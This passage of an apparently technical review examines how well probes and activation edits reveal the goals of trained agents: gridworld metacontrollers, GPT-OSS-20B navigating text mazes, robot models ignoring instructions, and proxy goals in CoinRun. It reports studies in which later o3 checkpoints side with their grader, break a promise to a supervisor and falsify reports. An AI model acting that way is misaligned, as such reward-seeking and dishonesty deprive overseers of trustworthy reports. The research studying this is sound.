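This objective doesn't require β to be near 0 or 1, but in the trained metacontroller it almost always was. The researchers describe the segmentation as essentially perfect, and in the example episodes they plot, the switches coincide with changes of subgoal. When they trained the base network and the metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start of the episode. They conclude that pretraining had already organised the base network's activations in a way that suits subgoals.

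To test whether each code stands for a particular subgoal, which good timing alone does not show, the researchers used a simulated ant that visits four colours. They collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then inserted them in episodes with other layouts. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the share of episodes in which the ant reached its target from 23 to 36 percent. They also inserted the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a transition absent from training, and success rose from 10 to 24 percent.

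These gains show that a code keeps some of its meaning in a new layout or at a new point in the sequence. But the ant still missed the target in most attempts. The researchers attribute this partly to how they obtained the codes, which was to sample them at random and then sort them by the colour the ant reached. The ant's base network was a recurrent model rather than the transformer they had probed, so the probes and the code tests examined different networks.

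### Reinforcement learning over codes

The final experiment used the codes to learn a harder task. In the grid, this task was 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, which has six pairs instead of three. None of the five transitions between its pairs appeared in the training tasks. The only reward was 1, given for completing the whole sequence.

A pretrained transformer sampling its own moves completes such a task on the order of once in a million attempts. If it starts with the right pair a quarter of the time and makes no mistakes within pairs, this rate means it makes each new transition about 8 percent of the time. With so few successes, reinforcement learning on individual moves has almost nothing to learn from.

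The researchers instead trained a new policy to choose codes, a method they call internal RL. Each code stays active until the switching unit signals a change, so the policy makes one decision per stretch of behaviour rather than one per move. This policy reached a high success rate in both the grid and the ant environment. None of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. One applied a version of GRPO, a standard method for fine-tuning language models, to individual moves. Another used internal RL with the jointly trained metacontroller. A third, which had to choose a new code at every step, succeeded relatively often at first but did not improve.

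The controllers provide causal evidence that the probes do not. Changing the activations in a learned way makes the network head for a different colour, and a policy can chain such changes into sequences the network had never seen. This shows that the network can act on a subgoal placed in its activations, but not that it stores the subgoal it has inferred from an expert in the same form, because a controller might add its own instruction instead of editing an existing one. One could test this by replacing the direction a probe uses for one subgoal with the direction for another and checking whether the predicted moves change to match.

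### Random layouts and constant physics

The design separates subgoals from layout well. The walls, the colours and the expert are placed at random in every episode, whatever the task, so the arrangement of the grid does not reveal the subgoal. The labels name colours, which can be anywhere, so a subgoal does not correspond to a fixed location. The code tests on the ant also separate subgoal from location, since a code that only meant "go to the top left" would not reliably lead to blue in a new layout.

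The study did not examine dynamics. A move in the grid always has the same result unless a wall or edge blocks it, and the ant's body does not change between tasks. One way to test whether the subgoal reading carries over to other physics would be to make the floor slippery in half the episodes. The transformer sees the expert's positions but not its past actions, so a failed step would hide the direction the expert had chosen and lower the evidence ceiling in those episodes.

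## A language model navigating a grid: where the goal is and which goal it is

The agents described so far were tested in the same kind of environment they learned in. A large language model instead has general training on text, and it receives its goal in words, in the same prompt that describes the maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in this setting in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They reconstructed maps of the maze from the model's activations and checked whether its mistakes were reasonable given those maps.

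Each prompt shows the whole grid as text, with one symbol for each wall, open square, agent or goal. The model writes its reasoning and names one move, and the next prompt shows the result. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model made optimal moves 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 percent in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model does not seem to have the cheese network's bias toward one corner.

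### Reconstructing the map cell by cell

The network keeps a list of numbers for every token (here, a symbol or word of the prompt), and each layer adds to those numbers. The running totals are called the residual stream. Arghal and colleagues recorded them at three formatting tokens that end the prompt, and again at the corresponding tokens after the model's reasoning. The formatting tokens are the same for every grid, so any information about a particular grid recorded there must have come from earlier in the text.

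To decode a cell, the researchers joined the recorded activations to the cell's coordinates. From these, a probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for all coordinates produced a map. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units did best on 11-by-11 grids, where it labelled 75.7 percent of cells correctly. A linear probe labelled 39.1 percent correctly on the same grids.

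Arghal and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But their linear probe had little chance of succeeding under any encoding. Its score for a label c has the form

score_c = w_c·h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c,

so the activations and the coordinates contribute separately. The difference in score between two cells is then the same in every grid, which leaves the probe almost no means of putting a wall in one place in one grid and elsewhere in the next. A fairer test would fit separate linear weights for each cell. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on a 5-by-5 grid that the agent discovers as it moves. They could decode the known part of the map linearly with very high accuracy.

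The 75.7 percent accuracy also needs a baseline. The outer ring of an 11-by-11 grid is always wall and makes up 40 of its 121 cells, so a probe can label a third of the grid from the coordinates alone. If it labels all of those cells correctly, its accuracy on the interior is about 64 percent.

The evidence for the goal's location is stronger. The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal cell as "goal" in 83 to 99 percent of cases, depending on grid size. It also gave that label to many neighbouring cells, so its precision was low. When the researchers kept only the most likely goal cell, it was less than two steps from the true one on average, even in the largest grids. Always guessing the centre of the largest grids would miss by about 6.5 steps on average if goals were evenly spread.

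Arghal and colleagues suggest that the blur around the goal reflects uncertainty in the model. Some of the blur may come from how they trained the probe, since they repeated examples of the rarer labels until all labels were equally common. With 60 open cells for every goal cell, this multiplies the odds of "goal" against "open" by 60. The probe would then give a cell with a 5 percent chance of being the goal a probability of 76 percent, and mark it as the goal.

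After the model had reasoned, map accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, while a separate decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. Arghal and colleagues propose that reasoning shifts the activations from the surroundings towards the immediate choice. The model may still have access to the map, because later tokens can draw on the grid in the prompt. But a monitor that looked for the goal's location only just before each move would be reading the activations when map accuracy is lower.

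### Judging actions against the decoded map

An agent with a mistaken map of its surroundings may take a wrong turn while pursuing the right goal. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at every step, computed the optimal moves on it and compared them with the model's actual move. On average, 82.5 percent of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded one. They attribute these failures to inaccurate representations of the grid rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

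Suppose the model receives this grid, in which # is a wall, A the agent and G the goal:

```
   0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0  # # # # # # #
1  # _ # _ _ _ #
2  # A _ # G _ #
3  # _ # _ _ _ #
4  # _ _ _ _ _ #
5  # _ _ _ _ _ #
6  # # # # # # #
```

The square to the agent's right is a dead end. The shortest route starts with a step down and takes seven moves. An agent that steps right first has to come back, so it needs nine. Suppose the decoded map shows open floor instead of the wall between the dead end and the goal. On that map the goal is three steps to the right, so stepping right counts as correct.

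The model may have represented the path as clear. It may also have represented the wall correctly but headed straight for the goal without checking the route, while the probe, which detected walls less reliably than goals, missed the wall. If the decoded map is missing walls, heading straight for the goal is often optimal on that map, so an agent that ignores walls will seem to be acting on mistaken beliefs. This would fit the variation across grids, where the decoded map accounted for 88.4 percent of wrong moves in grids with few walls but only 37.4 percent in full mazes.

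Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse rate, how often a move that is wrong on the decoded map is right on the true grid. Together, the two rates give a rough breakdown of all the moves.

| The move is optimal on | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89% | 66% |
| The true grid only | 9% | 13% |
| The decoded map only | 1% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% |

If the decoded map matched the model's beliefs exactly and the model acted on them, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid. In small grids, moves that fit only the true grid are more than six times as common as moves that fit only the decoded map, so most of the map's errors there must come from the probe. In the largest grids, the two kinds of move are equally common, so more of the errors could come from the model's mistaken beliefs.

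Even random errors in the map would make many wrong moves look optimal. In an open room, a step to the right is optimal whenever the goal is anywhere to the right. If the decoded goal were in a random place, any given step from near the middle would be optimal a little less than half the time. A useful control would add errors to the true grid at the probe's known rates, but in random places, and measure the percentage of wrong moves that became optimal. Only a result well below 57.9 percent would suggest that the model and the decoded map share mistakes.

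Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for the blur in the decoded map by accepting any move that was optimal for one of several likely positions of the agent and goal. With three or more candidates, the agent's moves fitted the decoded map better than the true grid. But each extra candidate can only increase the number of acceptable moves, so this comparison needs a control with random candidates too.

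Luo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They trained a linear probe to predict how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move, given what it had discovered so far. GPT-OSS-20B chose a wrong move in 37.7 percent of states, and the probe ranked a correct move first in almost all of those (37.5 percent of all states). On this evidence, the model usually has the information it needs and fails to use it. The two results are hard to compare because the grids differ and one probe decodes a map while the other decodes distances. The distance probe may also do some of the computation itself.

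### Copying activations between grids

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the decoded information affects behaviour by copying activations between runs. They used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even at the tokens for the altered cells. Copying them at all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer.

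Replacing every layer is almost guaranteed to succeed. Doing so at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and doing so at the token before the answer replaces everything the network uses to compute that answer. By this account, the formatting tokens before the reasoning, where the map was easiest to read, had no demonstrated effect on the move. As with deletion, a failure to change behaviour is weak evidence that the model does not use the information, especially since it can draw on the original text again.

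### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

That second figure is less striking than it looks, because fewer than 3 percent of moves were non-optimal. About half of all random steps would also go towards the key, since every step on a grid brings the agent either closer to a given square or farther from it. In another test with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often it took the same route when there was no key.

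They conjecture that the model has learned from games and other text to associate keys with progress. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it describes the key as able to unlock doors and stresses that the agent must pick it up before opening one. Describing the same symbol as a decoration in the prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

The researchers did not apply their map probes to these grids, so their results don't show whether the decoded goal shifts to the key when the model makes a detour or stays on the goal square while the model moves away from it.

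### One instruction for every grid

In the probing experiments, the model was always told to reach the square marked G. The probes recovered the layout and the target's location, but because the goal never changed, the experiments could not test whether the model's internal state encoded which goal it had. A probe that detected only the position of the letter G would score as well as one that detected the square the model was trying to reach. The physics never varied either, since every move into an open square succeeded.

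To test for goal identity, one could put two marked squares, R and B, in every grid and end the prompt with "reach R" or "reach B". The test set would pair each instruction with every grid and every placement of the letters. In this kind of network, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. Because the instruction comes after the grid, the activations at the grid's tokens would be the same under both instructions, and a probe on those activations would identify the goal correctly only 50 percent of the time.

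At the end of the prompt, a probe could presumably identify the goal easily, because the instruction has just stated it. A more informative test would train a probe to locate the requested square on prompts that say "reach R", then test it on prompts that say "reach B". If the probe still gives R's location, it has learned where that letter is. Giving B's location instead would show that the model represents the target's location in a way that carries over from one goal to another. Replacing the instruction with a few past episodes and their rewards would force the model to infer the goal.

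### Robots that receive a different instruction in the same scene

Several groups varied the instruction in this way in 2026, using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) told the robot to pick up each of six objects in each of ten simulated scenes, without changing the scene's starting image or the robot's position. Across four models, between 86.5 and 98.3 percent of attempts went to the object named in the scene's original instruction, and at most 13.0 percent went to the object requested.

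Jiang and colleagues probed two models, and in both a linear probe identified the requested object almost perfectly. The high score is unsurprising because the probe used activations averaged over the words of the instruction, which include the object's name.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap in five models. Probes identified the type of instruction with more than 99 percent accuracy, but the models' behaviour often hardly depended on it. When one model, π0.5, was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

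Their experiments also separate the target's location from the goal's identity. They recorded activations from the part of π0.5 that generates movement, then replayed them on a physical arm after moving the original object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, sometimes closing on empty air, so these activations evidently specified a place rather than an object. By contrast, editing activations at the instruction's position, on the language side of the network, restored the choice of goal in four of the five models when the robot had received no instruction.

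A robot that responds to a new instruction may still be using a memorised location. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) compares how several models behave when the instruction changes and when objects swap places. Three of the models went to the scene's usual target whatever the instruction. Models in the π family went to where the named object had been in training, even if another object was now there. A test for goal identity therefore has to move the objects as well as change the instruction.

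A probe for progress towards a goal can mislead in the same way. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how much of a task remained, and it explained 95 percent of the variance. When they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction and left the images unchanged, the prediction barely moved. In a related test, the robot reached for the original object in all ten episodes. They could train a probe to respond to the changed word, but that probe explained only 33 percent of the variance under the original instructions. Such a probe could correctly show no progress on the requested task while the robot competently carried out a different one.

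As in the corridor, a moving robot soon reveals its task, here through the camera images. In *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026), probes on image features computed without any instruction identified the robot's task from among ten with 69 and 84 percent accuracy by step 20.

Training data may explain much of the robots' failure to follow instructions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, changed the instruction for robots trained in two kinds of scene. The robot carried out the new instruction in 97 percent of trials when only the instruction had identified the task in training, but in none when the layout had also identified it. A single model trained on both kinds of scene followed the new instruction in 98 percent of trials in scenes where only the instruction had identified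 the task, and in none of the others. GPT-OSS-20B has had much broader training in following instructions, so it might well choose correctly between R and B where these robots would not.

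## What a decoded goal shows about proxy goals

Several of the robot models carried out the wrong task even though a probe could identify the instruction almost perfectly. A decoded goal can therefore be correct and still reveal little about what the agent pursues. This problem starts with the labels researchers use to train and score the probe.

### When the coin and the wall coincide

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran competently to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

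Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the coin's position from an agent's activations, using levels where the coin is next to the wall 98 percent of the time. A probe that detects only the wall will score 98 percent. A probe that detects the coin itself but makes a mistake in 3 percent of levels will score 97 percent, so a researcher who chooses the higher score will choose the probe that ignores the coin. On levels with the coin elsewhere, the first probe will score 0 percent and the second 97 percent. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on such levels separately and add more of them, since a random sample of 1,000 levels would contain only about 20.

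Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran past the coin far less often when coins were placed randomly in 2 percent of training levels, and randomizing more levels helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The share of training levels that must separate the proxy from the true goal depends on the environment. In two of the three gridworlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained on randomly drawn levels stopped following the proxy when about 10 percent of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, about 1 percent was enough.

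A randomly placed coin does not always separate the two goals, because it may lie on the way to the right end. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), tested a conventionally trained agent on 50,000 levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right at random did 3.63 percentage points worse. Collecting most of the coins is therefore no evidence that an agent seeks them. If the baseline misses the coin in about 44 percent of levels with random coin placement, randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of training levels makes the goals conflict in fewer than 1 percent of all training levels.

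Moving the coin away from the right end of a level may still leave several possible proxy goals, such as reaching the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases it ran through and kept going. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that it was the wall, even though the part of the network that chooses actions kept the agent moving past it.

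### An index and its content

A probe for goal identity reads a signal that works like an index number. The probe does not reveal the signal's content, which is what the agent pursues when the signal has a particular value.

Suppose every red box in the corridor's training episodes was tall and every blue box was flat. The robot could have learned to go to the tall box when red was rewarded and to the flat box when blue was rewarded. Its activations would then distinguish the two kinds of episode perfectly, on every floor and in every layout. In a test where red is rewarded but the red box is flat and the blue box is tall, a probe would still correctly decode red as the rewarded color, but the robot would walk to the blue box.

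Copying the signal between episodes would not show whether it selects a colour or a height if the red box was tall and the blue one flat, as in training. Copying the "blue" signal into a red episode would turn the robot towards the flat blue box in either case, which would show only that the signal controls its choice. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to copy the "blue" signal into an episode with a flat red box and a tall blue one. The robot would then go to the red box if the signal meant "flat".

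Langosco and colleagues also observed an agent pursuing something other than its task, in a game called Keys and Chests. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. If "open chests" had been one of several tasks, a probe might have correctly identified it as the current task even while the agent gathered keys it could not use.

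Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler to recognise than the intended goal or that occur more often. Keys are an example of the more frequent kind, since the agent must collect one before opening each chest. Researchers can use these expectations to decide which mismatched layouts to build first, but they cannot be sure they have identified every likely proxy.

### Two known preferences and one choice

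A language model's proxy goal can be the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for approval behaves like one that aims for the intended result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls aiming for approval "reward-seeking" and defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Finding the representation with a probe would establish only the first condition.

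Højmark and colleagues separated the two aims by changing the model's beliefs, much as Langosco and colleagues had done by moving the coin. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of Python code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference.

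The researchers then measured how often each copy's code had a feature f, such as single quotes. Their measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of answers with the feature and logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. They made the same comparison with the developer, represented by OpenAI's leadership, in place of the users.

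The documents had to describe two opposing preferences because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about a single party, on models they had trained to please a known party. The models changed their code by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

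When the user and the grader had opposing preferences, the method identified in most tests which of them each model had learned to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

The main experiment used versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

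The researchers also taught an early and a late version of the model that the grader and the leadership disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could then complete its coding task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Preferences in the documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
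| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Reversing the preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and broke its promise. A probe for the leadership's wishes could presumably have decoded them correctly from the model's activations at that point. In another transcript, the model recalled that the grader wanted single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double quotes. It may have followed the grader because it remembered only that preference.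 Højmark and colleagues picked both transcripts by hand, so they do not show how common each case is. Probing for both preferences in every episode would give an estimate.

Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explains the trend. Their evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and they did not check broadly for other changes the fine-tuning may have made to the models.

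In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5, linear probes showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When the testers steered its activations against the representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence that the model uses the representation, but the tests did not measure how often the model would satisfy the grader if it knew that its developers wanted something else.

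### Reward functions with the same best behaviour

A different difficulty is that an agent need not store any particular reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the reward for each move from state s to state s′ increases by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number to each state. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these additions is

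[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

All the terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so the addition changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose an agent is in room A or room B, and at each step it either stays or switches. The discount factor is 0.5. The first reward function in the table gives 1 whenever the agent ends a step in B. The second adds the term above with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2, and the third adds it with Φ = 2 for both rooms.

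| Move | Be in B | Go to B and don't leave | Avoid A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A to B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Under all three reward functions, going from room A to B and staying there earns 2 more than staying in A forever. An agent that always goes to B and stays there is optimal for each function, even though the three sound like different goals. It could follow this rule without storing any of the numbers in the table.

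Different reward functions can produce the same learning process. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives additional shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates of future reward are raised or lowered to match. Both make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of policies they behave identically.

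A probe's failure to find "reward for being in B" is weak evidence that the agent lacks the goal of reaching B. Researchers have a better chance of finding a signal that distinguishes episodes where the agent should go to B from those where it should go to A, so the labels in a many-task experiment should mark differences of this kind.

Despite this ambiguity, the difference between a coin and a wall as goals is still meaningful. Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction between reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal in every situation and those that only happen to agree in the situations observed. The three functions in the table are of the first kind, so it makes no practical difference which one an agent has. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right end of a level are of the second kind, because different behaviour is optimal for each once the coin is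 moved.

Changing the physics can also distinguish between goals that lead to the same behavior. Suppose an episode consists of one choice between trying to step into B and taking a safe reward of 0.75. The floor is slippery, so half of all attempted steps fail. One reward function gives 1 for arriving in B, and another gives 0.5 for each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Trying to step into B has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so the agent should take the safe reward. On a dry floor, the expected reward for trying rises to 1 under the first function but stays at 0.5 under the second, so the agent should step into B under the first and take the safe reward under the second.

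In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Two reward functions can give every action the same expected reward under one set of physical rules, yet differ by any amount under another set for the actions that work differently there. Testing an agent on several floors can therefore reveal differences between goals that coincide on one floor, as well as prevent a probe from confusing goal with physics. Skalse and colleagues suggest that behaviour from several environments could narrow down the possible reward functions.

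### Does a goal have an exact description?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal has no natural level of detail. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that particular piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry. If n conditions describe its goal, one can always add another, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between the two descriptions.

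They could not tell from the raw weights of separately trained networks which of two tasks each had learned. This failure concerns a different problem, which is that many mechanisms can serve the same goal. Both tasks required separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' centres and widths differed between tasks. Linear and nonlinear classifiers given the weights both performed at chance.

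If the networks had more than one layer, this failure may reveal little about goals. Two successive weights of 2 and 3 multiply an input by 6, and so do weights of −6 and −1. A classifier that receives the raw weights has to learn that such different weights have the same effect. Giving every network the same points and comparing the outputs would probably reveal each network's task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers' limitations might explain the result, though they favour the explanation that networks do not encode goals directly.

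Probing one agent across episodes avoids this problem, and it has worked with the maze agent that collected coloured keys in a fixed order. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a single network might still use different codes in different circumstances, which is another reason to test a probe on new floors and layouts.

This reply does not answer the objection about levels of detail. A probe can only distinguish between labels that researchers have supplied, so telling "red" from "blue" does not show whether the robot's goal is a red box, a tall box or a tall red box. If the rewarded box had the same ten features in every training episode, the goal might require any of 1,023 combinations of them. Ten tests, each using a box that lacks one feature, could show which of the ten the goal requires, but they would not test for any feature that researchers had overlooked.

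A statement about an agent's goal is relative to a set of alternatives. Once researchers specify the alternatives, the answer can be objective, since a robot choosing between a flat red box and a tall blue one will go to one of them. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

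Their example of the mouse that looks for something yellow also still holds. A more accurate probe would not change that, because the difference between cheese and other yellow things is outside the mouse.

### Belief and behaviour in a failed episode

Decoding may be most useful after an agent has failed, because the same failure can have causes that need different remedies. An agent with a wrong belief about its task may need better evidence or more exploration, while one with the right belief but a different aim needs training episodes in which pursuing that aim reduces its reward.

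Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept following a misleading partner. The agent may have believed that the partner's order was correct despite the negative rewards, or it may have registered that the order was wrong and followed anyway. Decoding its belief about the order from its memory would help distinguish these explanations.

In training, the lit lamp in the corridor was always on the rewarded box. Suppose the red box is rewarded in the current episode but the lit lamp is on the blue box. Decoded belief and behaviour can then combine in four ways.

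| Decoded belief | The robot goes to | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Red is rewarded | The red box | It acts on a correct belief |
| Red is rewarded | The blue box | It has a correct belief but follows the lamp |
| Blue is rewarded | The blue box | It acts on a wrong belief, or it follows the lamp |
| Blue is rewarded | The red box | Neither the belief nor the lamp explains this, so the probe may be wrong |

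If the robot wrongly believes that blue is rewarded and goes to the blue box, researchers can rerun the episode with the lamp on the red box. They have to check that the decoded belief is still "blue". If the robot acts on its belief, it will go to the blue box and fail again. If it goes to the red box instead, it will earn the full reward, but its success will show that it is following the lamp as a proxy.

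A wrong belief also does not show that an agent has the intended aim. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model can be mistaken about what its grader rewards. Such a model would have the wrong aim and a wrong belief about how to achieve it.

These explanations assume that the probe reads the agent's belief rather than the true goal. If the agent was nearly always right about the goal in the probe's training episodes, its belief and the true goal are as hard to tell apart as the coin and the wall. Researchers therefore need episodes in which the evidence misleads the agent, as a slip could in the correlated corridor.

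Even a fairly accurate probe can make wrong beliefs seem more common than they are. Suppose a robot fails 100 times by going to the blue box. In 80 cases it correctly believes that red is rewarded but follows the lamp, and in the other 20 it wrongly believes that blue is rewarded. A probe with 90 percent accuracy in both groups will decode a wrong belief in 8 of the first group and 18 of the second. That makes 26 apparent wrong beliefs instead of 20, and 8 of the 26 are probe errors. The maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B raise the same problem, since a decoding error can make a wrong move look reasonable.

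The belief also has to reach the part of the network that chooses actions. In the oracle bandit, the recurrent layer of the RL² agent encoded a fairly accurate belief that the agent did not use consistently. A researcher might have mistaken this inconsistency for evidence of a different goal, when the information had become harder to use on its way to the policy. Copying the belief from another episode into the policy's input would help rule this out.

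The robot must also be able to carry out either plan. If it sets out for the red box on a wet floor and runs out of time, its failure isn't evidence that it had a different goal. Researchers should check that it can reach both boxes under the same conditions, and look at the direction it takes as well as where it ends up.

Finally, the probe has to read the robot's internal state from before the robot learns the outcome. A robot that wrongly believes blue is rewarded will go to the blue box, receive a poor reward and may then correct its belief. If it does, a probe of its state at the end of the episode would show a belief that red is rewarded, and the earlier mistake would look like the pursuit of a proxy.
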